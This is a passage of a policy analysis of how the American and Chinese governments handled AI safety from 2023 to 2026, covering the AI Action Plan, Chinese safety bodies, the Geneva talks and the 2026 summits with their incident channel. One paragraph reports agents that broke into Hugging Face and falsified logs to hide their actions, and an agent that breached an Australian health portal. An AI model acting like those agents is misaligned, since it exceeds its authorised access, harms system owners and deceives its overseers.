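The administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarises its theme as keeping American supremacy in a race with China. The introduction, reproduced on Ernest Chiang's website, opens with the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance". One heading in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". Under that heading, the plan tells federal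 agencies to use America's position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for the American approach, as quoted in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* from the R Street Institute, a think tank that welcomed the plan.

The plan also covers much of the same ground as TC260. It has sections on biosecurity and on evaluating the national security risks of the most advanced models. *2025 AI Action Plan*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists evaluations and interpretability (research into what goes on inside a model) among the plan's priorities. The White House accepted that advanced models could be dangerous, but told officials to oppose China in the forums where the two governments might have discussed the danger. Of the American statements, only the plan gave officials an instruction that would have hindered a reply. It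 came ten months after Framework 1.0, seven after the company commitments and five after the launch of CnAISDA.

### What the American government did

China's exclusion from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the measure with the longest history. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories, as DigiChina notes, resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Six months later, at the Seoul summit, Raimondo launched a less inclusive network. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), its potential members were the governments that had signed the Seoul statement on AI safety science. China had not signed it, and Italy and Germany had signed but did not join the network at first.

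China had no safety institute to send to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which is the usual excuse for its absence, but this was a smaller obstacle than it sounds. The mission statement that the network adopted on 21 November (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes its members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices" that facilitate AI safety and evaluation. CAICT, an academy of the industry ministry that already evaluated models, might have passed as such an office if Beijing had put it forward and the members had wanted it. Nobody has published evidence that Beijing put CAICT forward or that anyone turned it down.

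*US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024) described the San Francisco meeting as a gathering of American allies. Raimondo had said in September that her department was still working out which other scientists might come. The Biden administration excluded the Chinese government but let some Chinese experts join the discussions.

In January 2025, Biden's last month in office, the Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List. In March, under Trump, it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of CnAISDA's eight members. A listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but according to AI Frontiers, the boundary is unclear in a technical field and a listing is sure to discourage people. An American scientist could presumably still debate loss of control with someone from the Academy at a conference, but it is less clear whether she could legally share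 the software she uses to test for it.

The United States usually lists organisations for military ties, not safety work. But within about ten weeks it penalised both the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit and a founding member of CnAISDA. A Chinese company or laboratory could reasonably conclude that taking part in international safety work would not protect it.

Members of Congress had meanwhile proposed legislation to restrict AI research collaboration with China. Singer and colleagues cite this legislation, and policymakers' fear that technical cooperation could improve China's military abilities, as reasons to expect little American interest in CnAISDA. The fear has some basis, because an evaluator who learns how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities learns something an attacker could use. Proposed bills have no legal force, but laboratories can see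 from them what may soon become illegal.

The American safety institute was also poorly placed to respond to anyone. Its founding director resigned soon after Trump took office. The institute chaired the international network, and $3.8 million of the $11 million committed to that network was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the administration had largely dismantled. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name but keeping many of its core functions.

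The shift towards national security had begun earlier. In November 2024, before the San Francisco meeting, the institute announced a task force with the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services to test AI for nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber dangers. Raimondo thought every country should agree on these subjects, but a body working with the Defense Department would find it hardest to share results on them with China, whatever tone its officials took.

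### Replies to the Framework, the commitments and the association

American officials do not appear to have replied publicly to Framework 1.0. Nine days after its release, Raimondo discussed one of its two catastrophic risks, the misuse of AI to make weapons, without mentioning the document. Endorsing it would have been awkward, because TC260 had listed foreign export restrictions among the risks of AI. TC260 also hadn't asked for an endorsement, so an American official who wanted to respond would have had to propose something, such as comparing how each country tests AI for weapons knowledge.

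The position had changed by the time Framework 2.0 appeared in September 2025. The Action Plan had been in force for less than eight weeks, and a friendly response to a text from a Chinese standards committee would have gone against its instruction on standard-setting bodies. That month Washington published its test of DeepSeek's models, which found them easy to misuse. The plan had also called for the government to evaluate Chinese models, though ABS-CBN's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* gives the example of "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" rather than misuse. A government that wanted to work with China on safety could have taken the DeepSeek results to CAICT, which had organised the company's promise to test its models. American officials have not said that they did this.

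The company commitments of December 2024 did not call for an American response. CAICT had drafted them for Chinese companies, and they appeared on Christmas Eve, in the last month of an outgoing administration. Three weeks later, the US added Zhipu, one of the 17 signatories, to the Entity List. When the commitments came out, Singer hoped they would help Chinese and Western developers agree on common practices while their governments could not. He cited Scale's advertisement as one example of American companies being "ready to race".

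CnAISDA is the strongest evidence that a Chinese approach went unanswered, because its founders built it for contact abroad and proposed at its launch that safety institutes share best practices. In March 2025 Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, warned that AI could open "Pandora's box" and called for the two countries to cooperate on governing it. Singer and colleagues report his remarks but mention no American reply. That same month the United States added the Academy to its Entity List.

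Still, nobody has shown that the association applied to join the network, wrote to the American institute or received a refusal. Its leaders may have asked privately, or they may have decided not to ask after reading the newspapers. In the second case, American conduct would have deterred them without any decision by an American official, and there would be little trace of it in the record. There was some contact, since American delegates to the Shanghai conference attended the association's evening meeting in July 2026.

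### The order of events

If American rhetoric discouraged Chinese safety work, Chinese institutions should have done less of it after the harshest statements. The table lists each American step with the Chinese moves before and after it.

| American step | Words or measure | Chinese moves already made | Chinese moves that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024: Raimondo launches the network without China | Measure | Bletchley Declaration | Framework 1.0, September 2024 |
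| 19–21 November 2024: commission proposes a race to AGI; network meets | Both | Framework 1.0 | Company commitments, December 2024 |
| 15 January 2025: Zhipu on the Entity List | Measure | Company commitments | MiniMax and 01.AI sign the Seoul commitments, February 2025 |
| 21–23 January 2025: Scale's advertisement; Trump's order | Words | Company commitments | CnAISDA, February 2025 |
| 11 February 2025: Vance's speech | Words | Launch of CnAISDA already announced for that day | Ambassador's call for cooperation, March; Politburo session on AI, April |
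| March 2025: Beijing Academy on the Entity List | Measure | CnAISDA | Politburo session, April; revised commitments, July |
| 23 July 2025: AI Action Plan | Words and instructions | All three institutions | Revised commitments, 26 July; Framework 2.0, September |

Chinese AI safety work continued throughout the period of American race rhetoric. Chinese companies signed their safety commitments five weeks after the network of AI safety institutes met without China. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments within a month of Zhipu's addition to the US Entity List. TC260 wrote more about loss of control in its second Framework than in its first. An American measure kept China out of the network, perhaps intentionally, which may have hastened the founding of CnAISDA, a body that could ask to join on China's behalf.

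Some of these pairs are weak evidence that one side was responding to the other. TC260 had probably been drafting Framework 2.0 for months before the Action Plan came out, and the plan and the revised commitments were only three days apart, too close for one to have influenced the other. CnAISDA's founders could not have been answering Vance, because DigiChina had reported their launch date on 6 February, before he spoke. His speech is also not evidence of how Washington received the association, because he gave it on the morning of the day the association was due to be presented.

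No company from any country has joined the Seoul commitments since the speech in February 2025, so the lack of new Chinese signatories does not show that the speech discouraged Chinese companies in particular.

The timing is more informative about Washington, which stayed silent even before the White House used harsh language. Framework 1.0 was public for more than four months of Biden's presidency, and the company commitments for nearly four weeks. His officials spoke of common dangers, and his government had discussed AI with Beijing in Geneva in May 2024, but they kept China out of the network and made no known reply to either text. Rhetoric could plausibly still have contributed, since Schumer and the commission were already using such language in 2024, and Raimondo's department might have feared their reaction to a Chinese delegation in San Francisco. Establishing this would require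 a memo, or a former official's account, of a proposal that colleagues dropped for that reason.

After January 2025, the timing of events can't show whether American speeches had an effect of their own, because rhetoric and policy changed at the same time and for the same reason. Voters had elected a president who wanted a lead over China and disliked his predecessor's AI policy, and his officials made speeches and trade rules to match. Older hostility to China in Congress, the controls on advanced chips, and the difficulty of verifying any agreement on AI could instead explain the lack of an American reply. China may also have influenced American rhetoric. DeepSeek announced a model thought to be the first rival to OpenAI's o1 on the day the San Francisco meeting opened, and released a stronger one in the week of Trump's inauguration.

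### Governments that spoke more mildly

Other governments approached Chinese bodies without the language of a race, and their experience gives some idea of what the United States might have gained. Britain did the most, and its ministers invited China to the Bletchley summit despite considerable criticism because they judged that the summit needed it. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology with a delegation of academics, and signed the declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic" harm. Britain then backed the *International AI Safety Report*, with Zeng Yi on its advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin as a senior adviser and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI among the writers. The British institute has also approached Chinese organisations directly, according to Singer and colleagues, who describe no resulting joint project.

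Singapore got further on the technical side, working with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming. Singapore belongs to the same international network as the United States, but that did not stop it from testing alongside a Chinese institute that Washington came to treat as a security problem. France, another member, let CnAISDA launch at the Paris summit.

These cases are evidence that Chinese bodies wanted to do more than make speeches, since a red-teaming exercise requires participants to do some work and let outsiders see how they do it. They also show that a government that wanted contact could have it. American scientists could have done what Singapore did until March 2025, when the Academy was added to the Entity List.

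The British and South Korean governments, which organised the Seoul commitments, approached Chinese companies before the May 2024 summit because they thought the promises would be worth much less without them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign. American race rhetoric is a poor explanation for the absence of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, because neither government had been talking of winning a war and Biden was still in office.

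Singer points to domestic politics. He thinks China issues its own version of a foreign idea first because the idea needs traceable Chinese roots to gain lasting legitimacy there. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent did sign the Chinese commitments seven months later. Mild language brought Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI into the Seoul commitments, but the three companies had not fulfilled them by late 2025.

On this evidence, a more welcoming United States could probably have had Chinese delegates at network meetings, some joint testing and regular contact with CnAISDA. These would have been worth having because testers who share methods can tell whether a reassuring result means that a model is safe or that the test was easy, and officials who already know each other can talk more easily during an accident. But none of the friendlier governments is known to have obtained access to an unreleased Chinese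 model or limits on what Chinese companies release.

The comparison could understate what was lost. The United States is home to most of the leading developers and controls exports of the chips that China wants, so Chinese leaders might have offered Washington more than they offered London or Singapore. The comparison could also overstate the effect of tone. Britain and Singapore were not running the Entity List, and this may explain their easier relations with Chinese laboratories more than anything their ministers said. Four governments are too few to separate the effect of rhetoric from that of export restrictions, and they did not act independently of Washington, which led the network and whose vice-president had told them in Paris that such partnerships were never worthwhile. An American offer of joint testing, made while the chip controls stayed in place, would have been a better test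 of how much the words mattered, but neither administration is known to have made one to any of the three institutions.

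## What happened when the two governments talked

American officials are not known to have answered the three Chinese institutions, but they dealt with the Chinese government. Between November 2023 and November 2026 the two governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, backed each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations and sent officials to one formal meeting on AI alone. Their presidents also raised AI at six of their own meetings. After most of these contacts each government published its own account. The two governments probably agreed on any promise that both reported, but a promise that only one reported may be no more than what that government hoped it had won.

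### One meeting in Geneva

In November 2023, both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm through deliberate misuse or problems of control. The signatories promised to study the risks and keep meeting, but they set no rules.

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco two weeks later and agreed that their governments should discuss AI. The governments did so in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the meeting as an exchange of views on technical risks, global governance and each side's other concerns. Officials below ministerial rank led both delegations. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American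 one, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), an article in a Carnegie Endowment magazine, describes a mismatch in which Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent foreign-policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. That description fits Yang better than his whole delegation, which also included officials from the science ministry, the state economic planner, the CAC and MIIT. The CAC and MIIT supervise the bodies that wrote Framework 1.0 and the company commitments later that year, so the people who could have turned a Geneva agreement into Chinese rules had colleagues at the talks.

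The two readouts overlap only in part. The White House reported an exchange on AI safety and risk management, and said the Americans had complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry also mentioned risks, but it added the use of AI for economic growth, called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and protested American restrictions on Chinese AI. Neither delegation had the power to settle the other's grievance in Geneva. Neither government announced a joint text or a date for a second round.

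The two governments found it easier to support each other at the United Nations. China co-sponsored the American resolution of March 2024 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and so endorsed that American phrase. The United States co-sponsored the Chinese resolution of July, which was about helping developing countries build AI capacity. In doing so it endorsed a call for a non-discriminatory business environment, which is the language China uses against export controls. The General Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. Neither is binding and both leave military AI aside, so the exchange required very little of either government.

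In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two governments' only specific promise in this period, and both reported it. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva meeting with producing the agreement. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment, and American officials had been urging China to follow, so China was the side that changed its position.

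The promise keeps the decision in human hands, but a war could still start if a computer misread a satellite image and wrongly warned a president of incoming missiles. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a complete ban on AI in the systems that warn of attacks and carry orders is unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on "red lines" for its use there. He also wants Britain, France and Russia to join. He was still proposing this in May 2026, eighteen months after Lima, which suggests that the two governments had not begun the detailed work.

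### The missing second round

AI Safety in China calls the period after Geneva a "two year freeze". Fudan University blames the second Trump administration, saying the next round never reached the agenda under it. That doesn't explain why there was no other round in the last months of 2024, when Biden was still in office and officials on both sides had hinted at one.

There is some weak evidence that China wanted to resume the talks. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. According to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025), Xi listed AI as a subject on which the two countries could work together, along with illegal immigration, telecoms fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. He did not name any risk from AI. Concordia AI thought the remark might show interest in reviving the dialogue, but also noted that discussions at that week's regional summit were more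 about developing AI than about its dangers.

China's dealings with Britain are better evidence. Concordia AI reports that the two countries opened a formal AI dialogue in 2025, with aims that included mutual learning and practical cooperation. A few days earlier, the Chinese ambassador in London had called for risk testing and assessments, and had warned that "some in the UK" might stretch the idea of national security until it harmed scientific exchange. Chinese officials had raised both subjects in Geneva, so they were probably willing to have a similar conversation with Washington in 2025, including the complaint about national security, if anyone there had wanted it.

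In January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for the official dialogue to resume. In February another Chinese expert, Fu Ying, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference.

### Beijing, May 2026

Washington's interest revived because two American models released or previewed that spring, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model" and warned that AI could be used for large-scale attacks on American banks. David Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March, and Bessent became the main American voice on AI at Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing from 13 to 15 May.

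Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminal groups. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, also reports him saying that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead. In Bessent's account, the United States could race and talk at the same time because it was winning.

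He later counted the AI talks among the trip's three most important achievements. But the White House's official list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft, rare earths, beef and poultry, and does not mention AI. The summit also created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, but neither made up for that omission. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concludes that the Board of Trade's limit to "non-sensitive goods" excludes AI and advanced chips.

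The Chinese government put the agreement on record on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of development and governance in general terms and did not mention a protocol or non-state actors, so only the American side had said what the talks would cover.

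Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. The next talks that both governments publicly acknowledged took place eighteen weeks later. In the meantime, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* treats that meeting as part of a season in which the two countries moved further apart.

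### After the summer's incidents

In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The American broadcaster VOA presents these events as proof of the danger the two governments wanted to be able to warn each other about. According to an article from Tsinghua University, a Chinese open model helped contain the Hugging Face agents. Washington had put the model's developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), on the Entity List eighteen months earlier.

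The governments agreed to a dialogue in May, before the incidents, so the incidents cannot explain that decision. They may well explain the dialogue's first concrete project, a channel for warnings. On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent called the talks "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade. Despite its headline, it has only one sentence on AI, at the end.

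Since Geneva, a vice-premier and a treasury secretary had replaced a department head and an acting envoy as negotiators. They were far more senior and could settle more, but they were responsible for trade and finance, and AI had become one item in a negotiation over tariffs, soybeans and minerals. That gave each side a reason to keep the AI talks friendly to protect the rest of the negotiation, but it also made the talks easy to suspend in a trade dispute.

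Xi came to Washington four days later. According to Moneycontrol's Hindi service, he told Trump that their countries, as the two leading AI powers, had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. On 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a separate channel for incidents and said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence".

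China's statement the next day called the same body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term "superintelligence", Reuters reported. The different names are harmless as long as both mean AI in general, as Trump's does. They could matter if officials have to decide which systems the dialogue covers, because researchers use "superintelligence" for a kind of AI that does not exist yet.

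The White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The analysts VOA interviewed thought much had to be settled first. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who had attended the Shanghai conference, suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Both governments would need rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

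These proposals would trigger warnings at different points. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital's network. Under Triolo's rule, Beijing would warn Washington about the break-in itself, perhaps in time to stop the damage. Under Chan's, it might wait until the hospital had to close. In both cases, Chinese officials would have to admit a Chinese company's failure to a government that restricts trade with such companies. Because such a warning could hurt the country that gave it, it would be much better evidence of concern than any readout. The same is true of an American warning about an American company.

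Within days Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". His position allows warnings and exchanges of information, but it seems to exclude the agreed limits on dangerous models that the Chinese and Western scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety had asked for in London that spring.

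### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest description of the American plan on 10 November, to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private American group. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also promised a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether it was working.

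Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including computing power they rent from data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi nevertheless met Trump at Shenzhen airport on 18 November, a rare honour, and the two held talks the next day.

China promised more cooperation on AI and drug control in its readout of the meeting, Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The United States had not yet published its own account at the time. Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety risks so that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

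The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November, after returning home, that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives two versions of the agreement from that interview. In one, people must be involved in "any military decisions". In the other, no "major military operation" should start without them. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not, so it could require an army to give up much less.

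VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put the agreement in a written statement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds takes part in the decision but prevents few mistakes. Liao says China's armed forces want AI precisely because it lets them act faster than an opponent. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

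On the same visit, Trump told the regional summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", but added that "we have to be careful". Euronews contrasted his position with Xi's under the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump and Xi had both sounded much the same in September.

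The White House had promised an exchange under the new dialogue by November. Published accounts of the presidents' talks in Shenzhen do not mention a separate working session of officials on AI. Neither government has reported using the incident channel. The two presidents are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida.

### Whether the Chinese institutions had a part

CnAISDA did not yet exist at the time of the Geneva meeting, and the meeting's only known connection to TC260 and CAICT was through the CAC and MIIT. No published account of the 2026 talks lists any of the three as a participant, though He Lifeng's team may have consulted any of them in private. CnAISDA's stated purpose was to represent China in discussions with foreign safety institutes, but the government did not publicly use it when such discussions reached the presidential level.

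The subjects of the talks, however, match much of what Chinese bodies had written. The table also includes proposals that Chinese experts published around the Beijing summit, which AI Safety in China collected. Xiao Qian works at Tsinghua, and Cai Cuihong at Fudan.

| Subject | Chinese proposals | What the governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by terrorists and criminals | TC260 warned that AI could help untrained people to make weapons | Bessent announced a protocol in May 2026; no text has appeared |
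| Tests before release | CnAISDA wanted safety institutes to share best practices; Xiao wanted technical exchanges on evaluation | Bessent said in November that he expected such an exchange |
| Warnings about incidents | Xiao and Cai both wanted a mechanism; TC260 had issued guidelines for grading incidents | The White House announced a channel in September, without defining an incident |
| Human control | TC260 put it first among its principles for trustworthy AI | The presidents agreed on nuclear weapons in 2024 and, by Bessent's account, on military decisions in 2026 |
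| Red lines for dangerous models | CnAISDA wanted scientists to agree on them | No reported discussion |
| Export controls | TC260 listed them as a risk of AI | China protested in 2024 and 2026; the United States tightened them |

This overlap shows that Chinese institutions had identified subjects the governments could work on, and it counts against the idea that the institutions' documents lacked substance. It does not show that anyone in the talks used those documents. The alert system was an American proposal, and Bessent's interest in non-state actors came from fear of cyberattacks on banks. The meaning of "human control" also changed, from TC260's concern with an AI system that resists its operators to the presidents' agreements about which decisions soldiers may hand to a machine that works as intended.

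Some of the experts' conditions also conflict with Bessent's aims. Cai wanted cooperation on equal terms and wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that Washington alone defines. Bessent had told Reuters that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world". This disagreement could prevent an exchange of testing methods even if both sides feared the same weapon. Xiao called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommended narrow subjects where the risks are plainly shared, which is roughly what the two governments chose.

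The summit encouraged some plain speaking within China. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security services, warned in an essay that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises. It cited the Mythos model as an example of how fast the technology was moving. The think tank is more official than Yao or Zeng, though it too only advises.

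### Talks in the middle of a race

The 2026 talks make it harder to blame the earlier silence on race rhetoric. Trump had said that whoever wins AI, wins. Just before the Beijing summit, the White House issued a memorandum accusing foreign actors, chiefly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models. Bessent told American television that China was "substantially behind us". Yet this administration proposed talks, which Beijing accepted, and set up a dialogue and an incident channel. Biden's officials, who had spoken of common dangers, managed one meeting. Chinese officials attended on every occasion.

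Chip controls do not seem to have been a complete barrier either. If China's main purpose in Geneva was to get relief from them, it should have lost interest when relief did not come. By 2026 Washington was licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, and around ten Chinese companies had approval to buy up to 75,000 each. Fudan University reports that Nvidia had not delivered any by the time of the Beijing summit, partly because China distrusted the American conditions, and in November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders". Beijing was passing up chips it could have had and protesting about better ones it could not, but it still asked for cooperation on AI safety. This weakens the sceptics' view that China talked about safety to get hardware, but doesn't refute it, because Xi also had a trade truce to protect, which runs out on 10 January 2027.

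Rhetoric did not prevent the talks, but it may have limited what they could achieve. An official who has heard Kratsios reject anything resembling global governance is unlikely to propose a shared limit on dangerous models. VOA reports a different explanation from Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations. He thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. If he is right, milder rhetoric would not have changed much.

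There is a better case that the two countries lost time. More than two years passed between Geneva and New York, and in that time Chinese bodies wrote nearly everything in the middle column of the table. Yet in the autumn of 2026 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University still described the most realistic goal as a conversation about how each country sees the risks, which had been the purpose of the Geneva meeting. If officials had kept meeting, they could have agreed on what counts as an incident, and perhaps on who answers the telephone, before any agents broke into Hugging Face.

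It is hard to say that the two governments would have opened a channel earlier. In 2024 Chinese regulators had reason to think their own companies' models were too weak to be very dangerous, and nobody has shown that Washington refused a specific offer from Beijing. The American government became interested when American models became alarming. Both governments seem to have responded more to the technology than to each other's words. If so, an earlier channel would have been a sensible precaution, but neither government felt much need for one. There is also no sign in the Chinese record that officials were ready in 2024 to report their companies' accidents to a foreign power.

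Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* accepts that distrust is fundamental, but argues that leaders who want cooperation also need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. Without them, leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". American administrations replace many senior officials every four years, and responsibility for the AI talks passed from the National Security Council to the Treasury. In China, the CAC is responsible for the Framework, MIIT for the company commitments, and a vice-premier in charge of trade for the negotiations. Triolo thinks the incident channel would need its own technical staff, perhaps drawn from existing safety institutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could supply those staff on the American side, and CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory on the Chinese side, but neither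 government has announced such an appointment.
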